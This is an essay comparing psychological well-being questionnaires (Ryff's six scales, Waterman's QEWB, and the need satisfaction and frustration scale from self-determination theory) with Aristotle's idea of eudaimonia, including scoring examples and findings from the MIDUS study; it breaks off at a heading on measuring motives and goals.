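# Psychological measures of eudaimonic well-being and how well they fit Aristotle's idea of flourishing

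## What Aristotle meant by flourishing and what a measure of it must capture

Aristotle, writing in the fourth century BC, used the Greek word "eudaimonia" for the highest human good. English translators usually render it as "happiness" or "flourishing". Since the 1980s psychologists have borrowed the word for a kind of well-being that goes beyond feeling good, which they call eudaimonic well-being. Their questionnaires for it include items about purpose, personal growth, autonomy and similar matters. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) also advises national statistical offices to collect data on eudaimonia, which its *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025) defines broadly as a feeling that one is living well.

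Aristotle thought of eudaimonia as something a person does, and does well, over many years, so he would not have accepted that definition. To judge whether a questionnaire score can still be evidence of eudaimonia, we first need to know exactly what he claimed.

### Aristotle's account

In *Nicomachean Ethics, Book I*, Aristotle observes that people do most things for the sake of something else. Craftsmen make bridles for riding, and cavalry ride for victory. Unless this chain goes on forever, there must be some end that people want for itself and for which they want everything else. Everyone calls this end eudaimonia and equates it with living well and doing well, but people disagree about what it consists in. Even the same person may pick health when ill and wealth when poor. Translating eudaimonia as "happiness" can mislead a modern reader because, as Richard Kraut points out in *Aristotle's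 Ethics*, his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Greek terms evaluate a life and do not simply describe someone's state of mind.

Aristotle quickly rejects several popular views of what flourishing is. People want wealth only for its uses, and honour depends too much on whoever bestows it. Virtue is not enough either, if it means only having a good character, because a person could have that and sleep through life or suffer the worst misfortunes. Nobody would call such a person happy "unless he were maintaining a thesis at all costs".

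To find something better, Aristotle asks what the function (*ergon*, or "work") of a human being is. For a flute-player or a sculptor, the good lies in doing their characteristic work well. Carpenters and tanners have such work, and so do eyes, hands and feet, so Aristotle thinks it would be odd if human beings as such had none. He then sets aside whatever humans share with other living things. Plants also feed and grow, and horses and oxen also perceive. What remains is an active life of the part of the soul that has reason, where "having reason" covers both thinking and the capacity of desire to be guided by thought. A lyre-player and a good lyre-player do the same kind of thing, but the good one does it well, and doing a thing well means doing it with the excellence proper to it. (The Greek word for excellence, *aretē*, which translators render as "virtue", covers excellences of intellect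 as well as of character.) Aristotle concludes that the human good is "activity of soul in accordance with virtue", and that if there are several virtues, the activity must accord with the best and most complete of them.

The weakest step is the claim that human beings have a function. Aristotle supports it with rhetorical questions, and a reader who thinks that carpenters have a function but people do not can reject the argument at this point. Kraut records a different objection, that the argument is too general. Even if living well consists in exercising certain skills, the argument so far does not show that those skills are justice, courage or temperance. Aristotle describes the particular virtues only in later books, and he expects his audience to have been brought up to enjoy acting justly.

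Activity is essential to Aristotle's idea of flourishing. He writes that it makes "no small difference" whether we place the chief good in possession or in use, because someone can have a good state of mind while asleep but cannot act well. He compares this to the Olympic Games, where the crowns go to competitors rather than to the strongest and most beautiful people present. On this view, a person with warm feelings and excellent principles who never does anything for anyone is not flourishing.

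Only some kinds of activity count as flourishing. In Book II of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle notes that someone can produce a grammatical sentence by luck, or at another's prompting, without being a grammarian. The conditions for virtue are stricter. A person acts justly in the full sense only when they know what they are doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a firm and settled character. The right act also varies with the person and the occasion. If ten pounds of food are too much for someone and two too little, a trainer does not prescribe six for everyone, because Milo, a champion wrestler, needs more than a beginner. No formula settles such cases, so they require practical wisdom (*phronesis*), the virtue of judging well what to do in particular situations. Aristotle distinguishes it from cleverness, the skill of reaching whatever goal one has. A scoundrel can be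 clever but not practically wise, because bad character distorts one's view of which ends are worth having.

Aristotle thinks good people enjoy acting well, and he denies that anyone who takes no pleasure in just acts is just. In *Book 10* of the same treatise, he says that pleasure completes an activity as the bloom of youth completes people in their prime. It accompanies the activity when the person and the object are both in good condition. But poor activities also bring pleasure, and as Kraut explains, Aristotle ranks pleasures by the activities they accompany. People who flourish in Aristotle's sense should, luck permitting, also score well on a happiness questionnaire. A correlation between flourishing and happiness scores would therefore be consistent with his view, and he would object only to inferring that people flourish from the fact that they enjoy themselves.

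Aristotle adds the words "in a complete life" to the definition because a short time is not enough to make someone happy. A child cannot yet be eudaimon, and people who call a boy happy do so because of his prospects. Priam, the king of Troy, prospered until old age and then met with ruin, and Aristotle says nobody calls a man happy who has ended like that. But he only partly agrees with the Athenian statesman Solon, who advised waiting for the end before calling anyone happy. He thinks that good character survives ordinary bad luck and that a happy person never becomes miserable, though a fate like Priam's rules out full blessedness.

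Scholars still disagree about the closing chapters, where Aristotle ranks philosophical contemplation above the life of practical virtue, which he calls happy only "in a secondary degree". Some think this contradicts the earlier books, while others think the two accounts fit together. Scholars also disagree about whether friends, money and political influence are part of flourishing or only conditions for it. Aristotle is clear that people can hardly do fine things without them, but much less clear on this question.

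### From happiness scores to eudaimonic scores

Psychologists who study well-being started from a different idea than Aristotle's. They usually study subjective well-being. Heintzelman (2018), in *Eudaimonia in the Contemporary Science of Subjective Well-Being*, gives the usual definition, which goes back to the psychologist Ed Diener in 1984: plenty of pleasant feeling, little unpleasant feeling, and a judgment that one's life is satisfactory. Researchers measure it by self-report, in which people answer questions about themselves, usually on a numbered scale. The OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* includes a typical question, "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?", which respondents answer with a number from 0 to 10. For feelings, survey designers prefer to ask about a short recent period, such as the past 24 hours, because the answers are more accurate.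 By 2023, according to the OECD, close to 90% of its member countries collected data on life satisfaction in national household surveys.

Self-report suits questions about satisfaction because people are the best witnesses available to whether they feel satisfied, and a statistical office can cheaply ask thousands of them the same question. But the wording and order of the questions can shift the answers, and so can cultural habits of responding. People also self-report objective matters such as income, the OECD observes, and they can be wrong about them. They can report on their conduct too, but others could check what they say, so the respondent no longer has the last word. Aristotle saw a particular difficulty with motives, remarking that wishes are hard to discern and that people pretend to wish to act justly even when they are not just.

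Some psychologists came to find subjective well-being too narrow a concept. Humanistic psychologists such as Abraham Maslow had already written in the 1960s about self-actualisation, roughly the fulfilment of one's potential. In 1989 Carol Ryff, whose own scales draw on a reading of Aristotle, objected that subjective well-being had come to dominate the research and argued for a broader conception of well-being. Abdallah and Mahoney (2024), in *Measuring Eudaimonic Components of Subjective Well-Being*, an OECD working paper, collect the reasons researchers have offered since, some of them philosophical. People want things other than happiness, and cross-cultural researchers add that non-Western societies often value it less. Eudaimonists also hold that how one lives matters more than the emotions that result.

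The other arguments for measuring eudaimonia are practical. Eudaimonic scores strongly predict health, educational attainment and other parts of subjective well-being. Separate scores for each component can also guide policy, since a group that lacks autonomy probably needs different help from a group that lacks purpose. These are good reasons to collect the data, but they don't depend on Aristotle's idea of flourishing, because a score can predict illness without measuring the human good. Governments have been slow to do so, though. Abdallah and Mahoney cite a 2023 review which found that all but four OECD members had at some time used a version of the OECD's core question on eudaimonia, but only six asked it regularly.

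The new measures came with two labels, "hedonic" and "eudaimonic" well-being. "Hedonic" comes from the Greek for pleasure, and Heintzelman traces the idea to philosophers such as Aristippus and Jeremy Bentham, who held that pleasure is the highest good. In practice, researchers use the label for subjective well-being, but it fits loosely because people judge their lives as a whole by their values and goals as well as by pleasure. "Eudaimonic" is used even more loosely. Psychologists have applied it to a sense of self-expression during an activity, a motive to develop the best in oneself, and a lasting trait of functioning well in the face of life's difficulties. Heintzelman finds little agreement on any one definition. The OECD counts eudaimonia as one component of subjective well-being, whereas most psychologists who use the two labels treat eudaimonic and subjective well-being as parallel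 categories.

Heintzelman says that eudaimonia became a subjective state when psychologists took up the concept. Alan Waterman and colleagues, for instance, defined it in 2008 as the feelings present when a person is moving toward self-realisation. Abdallah and Mahoney try to repair this by distinguishing eudaimonia from eudaimonic feelings. *Let's talk about wellbeing*, a paper prepared by the Hot or Cool institute, sets out their definition of eudaimonia as "behaving and thinking in ways" that typically further one's own long-term well-being and that of others. This definition brings behaviour and other people back into the concept, but it still identifies good conduct by its usual results, while Aristotle counted acting well as the good itself. After drawing their distinction, Abdallah and Mahoney concentrate on measuring the feelings, because the OECD guidelines they were advising on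 deal with subjective well-being.

### Five requirements for a measure

The psychologist Blaine Fowers complains in *Aristotle on Eudaimonia* that researchers have generally not explained how and why they adopted Aristotle's concept. One way to make the comparison explicit is to turn Aristotle's account into requirements and check each instrument against them. Five requirements seem to follow from the text.

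1. The measure concerns activity and not only states. It has to pick up what people do with their reason and character. Agreement with "I am capable of helping others" reports an ability; an account of whom one helped last month, and how, reports activity. Feelings can still count as further evidence, since eudaimonia, as Fowers reads Aristotle, includes subjective experience without stopping there. Philosophers' main objection to the existing questionnaires begins from this requirement.

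2. The measure distinguishes doing something well from merely doing it. A man may spend every Saturday coaching children and be a bully on the touchline. Counting his hours would miss the point, and so would asking whether he is proud of his coaching. The measure needs some standard of good performance that does not reduce to the respondent's own opinion.

3. The measure takes in judgment and motive. Two people hand in a lost wallet, one because it belongs to somebody else and the other because a camera is watching. Their conduct is the same, but on Aristotle's view only the first has acted as a just person acts. This requirement pulls against the demand for evidence of activity. An observer can record conduct but has to guess at reasons, while the person who knows the reasons may shade them or be mistaken about them.

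4. The measure extends over time. An answer about how life is going "these days" is one swallow. Researchers would have to return to the same people over years and look for a stable pattern, and even then any verdict on a living person would be provisional. Aristotle's own willingness to call some living people happy suggests that he could have put up with that.

5. The measure covers life with others. When Aristotle calls eudaimonia self-sufficient he means sufficient for a person together with parents, children, friends and fellow citizens. In Book V Aristotle adds that many people can exercise virtue in their own affairs but not towards their neighbours, and that the best person is the one who manages the second. It is therefore not enough to ask whether respondents feel loved and supported, which concerns what they receive. The measure must also reach how they treat other people.

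This list is an interpretation of Aristotle, who did not write one himself. It emphasizes what he says about practical virtue over his praise of contemplation. A reader who puts contemplation first would weaken the fifth requirement, because Aristotle says that a philosopher can contemplate alone. The list treats money and health as conditions for acting well, so it does not require a measure to include or exclude them. It also omits some of his views that few people would now defend, such as that only free men had the potential for full virtue and that a very ugly man was not very likely to be happy.

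The five requirements apply only to the claim that a score shows how far someone is flourishing in Aristotle's sense. Anyone who rejects his account may reject them too. If well-being is simply pleasure, or getting what one wants, a questionnaire need not measure how well people act or why, and a life-satisfaction score may already be close to an adequate measure. A scale may also measure purpose or autonomy accurately, and be well worth having, without meeting any of the five. Even when a score is meant to show flourishing in Aristotle's sense, the requirements should be applied with some leniency, because he thought an educated person looks for only as much precision as the subject allows, and he expected conclusions about how to live to hold for the most part.

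## Ryff's scales and Waterman's questionnaire

The psychologist Carol Ryff published scales for six aspects of well-being in 1989, partly in response to Norman Bradburn. In 1969, Bradburn had translated Aristotle's "eudaimonia" as happiness, which he treated as a balance of pleasant and unpleasant feelings. Ryff and Singer (2008) recall in *Know Thyself and Become What You Are* that Ryff drew on Alan Waterman's work to call this a mistranslation. In her view, it left out the most important part of eudaimonia, striving for excellence based on one's own potential.

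Ryff's criticism extended beyond Bradburn to the usual measures, which she wrote in 1989 had "neglected important aspects of positive psychological functioning". She quotes this line in *Well-Being With Soul* (Ryff, 2018), an essay on how the scales came about. Survey researchers had been asking about happiness, satisfaction and mood without much theory of what it means to function well. Clinical and developmental psychologists had plenty of theory but no credible way to measure what they described, so Ryff set out to give them one. According to *In Pursuit of Eudaimonia* (Ryff, 2023), the scales exist in 40 languages and have generated more than 1,200 publications.

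### The theorists and Aristotle

Ryff looked for points of agreement among earlier writers who had worked in very different ways. Ryff (2026), in *Eudaimonia as Personal Growth*, describes some of their methods. Abraham Maslow formed his picture of self-actualisation by studying friends, associates and historical figures he thought well developed. Carl Rogers based his "fully functioning person" on clients in therapy. Carl Jung worked largely from crises in his own life. Gordon Allport, who wrote about maturity, relied mostly on his own reflection and admitted that psychology alone could not settle what maturity was, because the question also required ethical judgment.

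Ryff also drew on Erik Erikson, who described the challenges of successive stages of life, such as forming close unions and later guiding younger people; Marie Jahoda, who tried to define mental health as more than the absence of illness; and Viktor Frankl, who wrote about finding meaning in suffering. Agreement among so many writers is some reason to take their shared themes seriously, but it is weaker evidence than agreement among independent studies. Most of them were twentieth-century Europeans or Americans with similar ideals, and Ryff and Singer call autonomy "the most western" of the six dimensions.

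Ryff and Singer read Aristotle as a philosopher of self-realization. On their account, the highest good is to achieve the best within us, each "according to his or her own disposition and talent". They rely on the philosopher David Norton, whose *Personal Destinies* (1976) describes eudaimonism as the duty to know one's *daimon*, a kind of spirit given to each person at birth, and to live in accordance with it. The title of their paper joins two Greek imperatives that Norton discusses, to know oneself and to become what one is.

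Ryff and Singer acknowledge that their reading of Aristotle leaves much for other authors to supply. They say he wrote far more about virtue as a middle course between excess and deficiency than about making the most of one's talents, so Ryff took the specifics of self-realization from developmental psychology. They also note that Aristotle wanted to guide conduct, not describe well-being, and they therefore treat only some of the *Ethics* as relevant. Their emphasis on the individual comes mostly from Norton, whereas Aristotle's function argument starts from the capacity for reason that human beings share. The philosopher Xavier Symons and the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele later criticised Ryff and Singer's interpretation.

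Ryff has since put more weight on virtue. In a 2026 article, she argues that Aristotle's view of excellence was "singularly concerned with virtue and ethics" and warns that pursuing one's own growth without moral standards can harm other people. She cites Harriet Tubman and Mohandas Gandhi as examples of growth in the service of others. The article does not propose new questionnaire items that reflect this emphasis.

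### The six dimensions

Ryff described high and low scorers on each dimension before anyone wrote an item. The table condenses those descriptions and gives one item for each.

| Dimension | High scorer | Low scorer | Sample item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-acceptance | Has a positive attitude to themselves, faults included, and to their past | Is disappointed with the past and wishes to be different | Being "pleased with how things have turned out" |
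| Positive relations with others | Has warm, trusting relationships and cares about others' welfare | Has few close relationships and resists the compromises that keep them | "I enjoy personal and mutual conversations with family and friends." |
| Personal growth | Feels that they are developing and is open to new experience | Feels stagnant, bored and unable to change | "For me, life has been a continuous process of learning, changing, and growth." |
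| Purpose in life | Has goals and finds meaning in the present and the past | Has few aims and little sense of direction | "I have a sense of direction and purpose in life." |
| Environmental mastery | Manages everyday affairs and finds or creates surroundings that suit them | Struggles with everyday affairs and misses opportunities | "I am quite good at managing the many responsibilities of my daily life." |
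| Autonomy | Resists social pressure and judges themselves by their own standards | Worries about others' opinions and leans on them for important decisions | "I tend to be influenced by people with strong opinions." (agreement lowers the score) |

Ryff intends self-acceptance to be richer than self-esteem. It includes coming to terms with the dark side of the self, which Jung called the "shadow", and accepting the life one has led, as Erikson described. Environmental mastery overlaps with a sense of control, but Ryff and Singer say it emphasizes finding or making a setting that fits one's needs and abilities. A shy person who leaves a sales job for one in a workshop would show it. Autonomy comes largely from Maslow and Rogers, who admired people who did not look to others for approval.

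Ryff and Singer consider personal growth the dimension closest to Aristotle because it concerns realizing one's potential. Purpose draws more on Frankl and Jean-Paul Sartre than on the *Ethics*. For positive relations, they can point to Aristotle's long discussions of friendship, though they also cite Erikson, Maslow and Bertrand Russell.

### From items to a score

Several writers independently composed about 80 statements for each dimension. Ryff removed those that were ambiguous or redundant, that fitted the definition badly, or that everyone would answer alike. Young, middle-aged and older adults then answered the remaining 32 per dimension. Each statement had to correlate more strongly with the total for its own dimension than with the total for any other. Ryff deleted failing statements one at a time, recalculating the correlations after each deletion, until 20 per dimension remained,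 half worded positively and half negatively.

This procedure makes each scale internally consistent and reduces the overlap between scales. It cannot show that people who agree with the personal growth items are in fact growing, because at every step the researchers compared answers only with other answers. Researchers still dispute whether the items form six separate factors.

With 20 items per dimension the questionnaire ran to 120 statements, and shorter forms soon followed. The common ones have 3, 7, 9 or 14 items per dimension, which makes 18, 42, 54 or 84 in all. Respondents mark their agreement on six or seven points, depending on the version. Scoring on six points, where 1 means strong disagreement and 6 strong agreement, works like this:

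1. For positively worded items, keep the answer as it is.
2. For negatively worded items, subtract the answer from 7, so that strong disagreement earns 6 points. (On a seven-point version, subtract from 8.)
3. Add up the items for each dimension, or average them. Each dimension gets its own score.

Suppose Marta, who is 58, answers the six personal growth items that Ryff prints in the 2026 article. She gives 5 to the statement that life has been a process of learning and growth, 6 to the importance of new experiences that challenge how one thinks, and 4 to having developed a lot as a person, for a subtotal of 15. On the negative items, she gives 2 to not having improved much over the years, 1 to having no interest in activities that would expand her horizons, and 4 to disliking situations that force her to change old habits. Reversed, these scores become 5, 6 and 3, which add 14 points. Her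 total is 29 on a scale from 6 to 36, an average of about 4.8 per item. Because the total means little by itself, a researcher would compare it with other people's scores or with Marta's own score from ten years earlier.

The reversed items prevent people from scoring high just by agreeing with everything. Someone who answers 5 to all six statements gets 15 points for the positive items and only 6 for the negative ones, for a total of 21, which is exactly the midpoint. Reversing items does not correct the scores of respondents who read every item carefully but have too high an opinion of themselves.

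### What the scales have shown in MIDUS

Much of the evidence comes from MIDUS (Midlife in the United States), a national study that began in 1995 with about 7,100 adults aged 25 to 74. In the first round, older people scored higher than younger people on autonomy and environmental mastery but much lower on purpose and personal growth. People with more education generally scored higher, with the largest differences in purpose and growth. In 2008, Ryff and Singer could not tell whether the age differences came from ageing or from differences between generations.

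In *Educational disparities in 20-year trajectories of psychological well-being in a national sample*, Boylan, Choi and colleagues (2025) analysed three rounds of answers from 6,908 people, almost two thirds of whom had answered at least twice. They converted each of Ryff's six dimensions to a scale from 0 to 1 and allowed for gender, race, income, work status and chronic illness. Over the 20 years, positive relations improved and the other five dimensions declined, with personal growth falling most. Among respondents who were over 60 at the start and had no education beyond high school, personal growth dropped by about 0.12 from one round to the next, compared with 0.02 for purpose.

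Autonomy and mastery also declined, most steeply in the oldest group. The higher scores of older people in 1995 therefore did not mean that individuals gain autonomy as they age. The evidence on mastery is less clear, because an earlier analysis of about ten years of data found that it rose.

The education gap widened for personal growth and narrowed for purpose in life. At the start, respondents with a bachelor's degree scored about 0.06 higher on personal growth than those with a high school education or less, and the estimated slopes imply a gap of nearly 0.12 by the third round. On purpose in life, respondents with a degree began 0.08 ahead, but their scores fell faster, which left a gap of about 0.05. These differences are modest; Boylan and colleagues put the effects of education at between 0.05 and 0.20 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is a typical distance between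 a person's score and the average.

The size of the 20-year declines is uncertain. The first round used three items per dimension and the later rounds used seven. Some statements are easier to agree with than others, even when the scores are put on a common scale, so part of the fall in personal growth may come from the change of items. Comparisons between education groups are safer because everyone received the same items in the same round. People who dropped out also tended to be poorer and sicker, so the study may understate the losses among disadvantaged people.

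MIDUS also recruited a new national sample in 2012, after the Great Recession. Its members had lower household incomes after inflation and worse health than the 1995 sample, even though the share of American adults with a college degree had risen from 24.8% to 33.2% between the two samples. Ryff reports that they also scored lower on many aspects of both eudaimonic and hedonic well-being. Researchers will be able to extend the comparison using data from *Midlife in the United States (MIDUS Refresher 2), 2022-2024* (Ryff, Williams and colleagues, 2026).

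Ryff and Singer conclude from the education gaps that society distributes opportunities for self-realization unequally. This is plausible, since schooling leads to better jobs and more choices. The wording of the items may also contribute to the gaps. A graduate may find it natural to endorse "activities that will expand my horizons", while someone who has learned a trade and raised a family may have grown just as much without thinking of it in those terms.

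Disadvantaged groups do not always score low, either. Ryff, Boylan and Kirsch (2021), in *Eudaimonic and Hedonic Well-Being*, review evidence that Black adults in MIDUS scored higher than white adults on all six dimensions, although Black Americans generally report less happiness and life satisfaction. Experiences of discrimination lowered the scores, so the difference would have been larger without them. Ryff and colleagues suggest that facing hardship may build purpose and growth, with help from religious life and a positive group identity.

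### Waterman's questionnaire

Alan Waterman, whose work had helped Ryff frame her objection, published the Questionnaire for Eudaimonic Well-Being with colleagues in 2010. *Reconsidering the structure of the questionnaire for eudaimonic well-being*, a study of Japanese adults, describes it as the first scale designed specifically for eudaimonic well-being. Ryff had designed her scales to measure psychological well-being in general.

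Waterman and colleagues started from what philosophers of the time were writing about eudaimonia, whereas Ryff had drawn mainly on theories of mental health and development. Cromhout, Schutte and colleagues (2022), in *Further Investigation of the Dimensionality of the Questionnaire for Eudaimonic Well-Being*, set out the six elements that resulted:

- self-discovery, or finding out who one is
- a perception that one is developing one's best potential
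- a sense of purpose and meaning, which includes deciding what to use one's talents for
- considerable effort in pursuit of excellence
- intense involvement in activities one finds meaningful
- enjoyment of activities because they express who one is

This list omits self-acceptance and good relationships, two of Ryff's dimensions, but includes effort and involvement. Those two items are the best reason to consider Waterman and colleagues closer to Aristotle, who located the good in activity. They divided eudaimonic well-being into an objective part, the behaviour involved in pursuing eudaimonic goals, and a subjective part, the accompanying experiences, which they called "feelings of personal expressiveness". People may want satisfaction for its own sake, but on this theory personal expressiveness results from pursuing one's purpose and developing one's potential. This partly resembles Aristotle's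 remark that pleasure completes an activity. However, Waterman's list requires that an activity suit the person and engage their effort, while Aristotle also required it to accord with virtue.

The questionnaire has 21 statements about "how you may feel things have been going in your life", according to the instructions reproduced in *How Eudaimonia Impacts Global and Differential Life Satisfaction*. The item "I believe I have discovered who I really am" seems to address self-discovery, and "I find a lot of the things I do are personally expressive for me" seems to address expressiveness. These matches are guesses, however. Cromhout and colleagues point out that Waterman's team did not assign items to the six elements, because the team regarded the elements as aspects of a single thing.

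They therefore calculated a single total. Respondents answer from 0 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree), and the scorer reverses the seven negatively worded items by subtracting each answer from 4. The total runs from 0 to 84, as *Nature-Based Physical Activity and Hedonic and Eudaimonic Wellbeing* explains. Because fourteen items are positive and seven are negative, the questionnaire corrects less well for people who agree with everything. Someone who marks 3 throughout gets 42 points from the positive items and 7 from the negative ones, for a total of 49, which is above the midpoint of 42.

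Waterman's team tested the questionnaire on American students, and most later researchers have also used students or young adults. Cromhout and colleagues tested it on four South African samples. In the sample of older adults, whose average age was 40, none of their statistical models fitted the answers well, and they advise against using the questionnaire with that group. They suspect that eudaimonic well-being may show itself differently at different ages. This is a weakness in an instrument meant to reflect Aristotle's idea of a complete life.

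### What the answers describe

Respondents can report what they do, how they feel, how they judge themselves or their lives, or what they value. The table sorts all 21 of Waterman's items into these categories, along with 20 of Ryff's items that Ryff, alone or with colleagues, or Boylan and colleagues have published as examples. Agreeing with a statement marked (R) lowers the respondent's score.

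| What the answer describes | Twenty of Ryff's items | Waterman's 21 items |
|---|---|---|
| Activity, or a habit of acting | Making decisions without following everyone else; being influenced by people with strong opinions (R); not wandering aimlessly through life | Getting intensely involved in daily activities; finding it hard to get invested in them (R); knowing one's best potentials and trying to develop them |
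| A feeling | Enjoying conversations with family and friends; feeling in charge of one's situation; being pleased with one's life story; getting worn down by daily demands (R); disliking situations that require change (R) | Feeling best when doing something worth great effort; feeling really alive when using one's potentials; finding activities personally expressive |
| A judgment of oneself or one's life | Confidence in one's opinions; being good at managing responsibilities; life as continuous growth; having developed a lot; not having improved much (R); mutual trust with friends; having had few warm relationships (R); having direction and purpose; not knowing what one is trying to accomplish (R); thinking less well of oneself than most people do (R) | Having discovered who one is; having core beliefs that give life meaning; having found one's purpose; knowing what one was meant to do;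 knowing what to do because some actions feel right; others knowing better what is good for one (R); not having worked out what to do with life (R); confusion about one's talents (R) |
| A preference or value | Thinking it important to have challenging new experiences; having no interest in broadening one's horizons (R) | Caring more about enjoyment than about impressing people; being unable to continue with unrewarding activities; wanting one's activities to serve worthwhile purposes; wanting to feel fulfilled by them; wishing things came easily (R); not understanding why some people work so hard (R); thinking difficult things not worth doing (R) |

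On this sorting, three of Ryff's 20 items and three of Waterman's 21 describe activity. Some placements are debatable. For example, enjoying conversations implies having them, so a reader could move that item to the first row. Waterman's item about potentials combines a claim to self-knowledge with a report of effort. His two items about involvement concern how absorbed people are in whatever they are doing, so a devoted nurse and a devoted gambler could give the same answer.

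Ryff's descriptions of high scorers refer to conduct more than her published items do. She describes a high scorer on positive relations as "concerned about the welfare of others", but the three sample items for that dimension cover enjoying conversation, trusting and being trusted, and having experienced warmth. A high scorer on environmental mastery makes effective use of opportunities, but the matching items cover whether respondents think they manage well, feel in charge or get worn down.

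## Self-determination theory: measuring needs, motives and goals

Ryff and Waterman built their lists from what earlier writers admired in people who live well, whereas the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan came to well-being from the study of motivation and asked what people need to function well. Their self-determination theory names three basic psychological needs: autonomy (a sense of acting willingly), competence (a sense of being effective) and relatedness (a sense of close and caring connection with others). Ryan and Deci (2017), in *Self-Determination Theory*, identify these needs from experiments and from what happens to people's potential under poor or oppressive conditions.

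Self-determination theory defines autonomy differently from Ryff, whose scale scores people lower if they rely on others when making important decisions. Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues (2014), in *Basic psychological need satisfaction, need frustration, and need strength across four cultures*, stress that autonomy in Ryan and Deci's sense is not independence. A student who follows her parents' advice because she values it acts autonomously, while one whose parents push her out of the house to "stand on her own feet" may be independent without having chosen to be.

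### What makes something a need

People often say they need a thing they merely want. Ryan and Deci use the word in the sense in which the body needs vitamins, so that going without does harm even to someone who has never heard of them. This is a strong claim, and Martela and Sheldon (2019), in *Clarifying the Concept of Well-Being*, set four conditions for accepting it:

1. Satisfying the need directly makes people feel better, and frustrating it makes them feel worse, whether or not they or their culture value it.
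2. Satisfying it over a long period brings lasting benefits, such as better health or success at school and work.
3. The need explains why other things are good for people. If employees are happier under a supportive manager, the reason should be that they feel more autonomous, competent or connected.
4. All this holds across cultures.

Further evidence can strengthen the case, for instance a plausible evolutionary origin or signs of the need in infants.

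Martela and Sheldon think the three needs currently meet these conditions better than any rival. In a Gallup survey of 155 countries, indicators of each need predicted subjective well-being about equally well in different regions. An analysis of 36 samples found that autonomy correlated with subjective well-being as strongly in East Asia as in the United States. In an experiment, researchers taught people a game and varied the support they gave for each need. Each kind of support improved mood, motivation and performance.

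Researchers have also tested self-actualisation and meaning, which are close to Ryff's personal growth and purpose, but neither qualified as a need. Martela and Sheldon leave the list of needs open, with safety and beneficence (having a good effect on other people) as possible additions. The only social need currently on the list is relatedness. Adding beneficence would bring the theory a little closer to Aristotle, for whom treating others well is part of flourishing.

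### The need satisfaction and frustration scale

Chen and colleagues developed the Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Frustration Scale, now the usual questionnaire for the three needs. It measures frustration as more than a lack of satisfaction. For example, a night watchman who works alone may have no close colleagues, but a clerk whose colleagues shun him has his need for relatedness actively blocked.

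The researchers gave 42 statements to 1,051 students in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States. They used half of the sample to choose the best statements and the other half to check the choice. They dropped statements that did not work the same way in all four countries. For example, they cut "I feel free to do things my own way" because in Chinese it may suggest independence rather than willingness. This left 24 statements, four on the satisfaction and four on the frustration of each need, which respondents rate from 1 (completely untrue) to 5 (completely true).

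| Need | A satisfaction item | A frustration item |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | "I feel that my decisions reflect what I really want" | "I feel pressured to do too many things" |
| Competence | "I feel capable at what I do" | "I feel insecure about my abilities" |
| Relatedness | "I feel connected with people who care for me, and for whom I care" | "I feel the relationships I have are just superficial" |

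Each score on the scale is the average of four answers. For example, Inês, a junior doctor who loves medicine but works punishing shifts, might answer the autonomy satisfaction items with 3 for having choice and freedom, 4 for decisions that reflect what she wants, 4 for choices that express who she is and 5 for doing what interests her. On the autonomy frustration items, she might give 4 for doing most things because she has to, 3 for feeling forced, 5 for feeling pressured and 4 for days that feel like a chain of obligations. Both sets average 4.0, so she has high satisfaction and high frustration at once.

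A researcher who wants a single autonomy score might reverse the frustration items by subtracting each answer from 6. Inês's frustration average would then become 2.0 and her combined score 3.0, the midpoint of the scale. A colleague who marked 3 for every item, and who neither loves the work nor feels driven by it, would get the same score.

Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the difference between need satisfaction and need frustration matters. They estimated how strongly each score predicted three outcomes with the other held constant. The estimates are standardised, so .50 means that people one standard deviation higher on the predictor are half a standard deviation higher on the outcome. Need satisfaction predicted life satisfaction (.51) and vitality (.73) but not depressive symptoms. Need frustration predicted depressive symptoms (.60) but had only a weak link with life satisfaction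 (−.19) and none with vitality. The pattern was the same in all four countries. It also did not depend on how much the students wanted their needs met, as one would expect if people need these things whether or not they want them.

Overall satisfaction and overall frustration were very strongly negatively related (−.84), so people like Inês are probably uncommon. All the items in a set of four also point the same way, so someone who tends to agree with every statement will score like Inês even if their life is nothing like hers. The respondents were all university students, and they answered only once, so the study cannot show that need satisfaction causes well-being. It also cannot rank countries. Average autonomy satisfaction ran from 3.42 in China to 4.24 in Peru, but the researchers had shown only that the items relate to the needs in the same way in each country, so a 3 in China and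 a 4 in Peru may reflect similar levels of satisfaction.

Of the 24 statements, 22 contain the word "feel" or "feeling". The other two are about having "serious doubts" about one's ability and having "the impression" of being disliked. This wording fits Ryan and Deci's definition of the needs as experiences, but it means that the scale alone cannot measure eudaimonia as they understand it.

### Eudaimonia as a way of living

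Ryan, Huta and Deci (2008), in *Living well*, separate the outcome of feeling happy from the process of living well, and use "eudaimonia" for the process. Ryan and Deci developed this idea further in a 2013 chapter with the philosopher Randall Curren. Ryan and Martela (2016), in *Eudaimonia as a way of living*, complain that many psychologists have turned eudaimonia into a deeper or richer kind of happiness. They point out that Aristotle wondered whether dishonour after a man's death could affect his eudaimonia, which would be an odd question if eudaimonia were a feeling. People can also be moved to awe, or find something deeply meaningful, while living badly.

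This puts self-determination theorists at odds with Waterman, who counted feelings of personal expressiveness as the subjective part of eudaimonic well-being. It also brings them closer to Aristotle than any other psychologists discussed so far.

According to Ryan and Martela, people live eudaimonically when they pursue intrinsic goals, act autonomously and live reflectively. Intrinsic goals include personal growth, close relationships and contributing to one's community, while extrinsic goals include wealth, fame and an attractive image. A person's goals are distinct from their motives, which are their reasons for pursuing those goals. For example, a daughter may study medicine with the intrinsic goal of helping the sick, but pursue that goal only because her father would be furious if she stopped.

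Living this way should satisfy the three needs, which should in turn produce happiness and vitality. Suppose Dan joins a choir because he loves singing and wants to improve and get to know his neighbours, and he occasionally asks himself whether the evenings are well spent. He will probably come to feel that he sings by choice, that he is getting better at it and that he belongs, and the theory predicts that this will make him happier. If he had joined to impress his boss, he might benefit much less from the same activity.

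Ryan and Martela connect intrinsic goals with Aristotle's distinction between *praxis*, action that is an end in itself, and *poiesis*, making something for a further end. The parallel is loose, because a person who wants to grow wants something for its own sake, but Aristotle also required the thing to be worth choosing and the person to choose it well. In their summary, Ryan and Martela add benevolence to the list of eudaimonic ways of living, which brings their account closer to Aristotle's.

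### Measuring motives and goals

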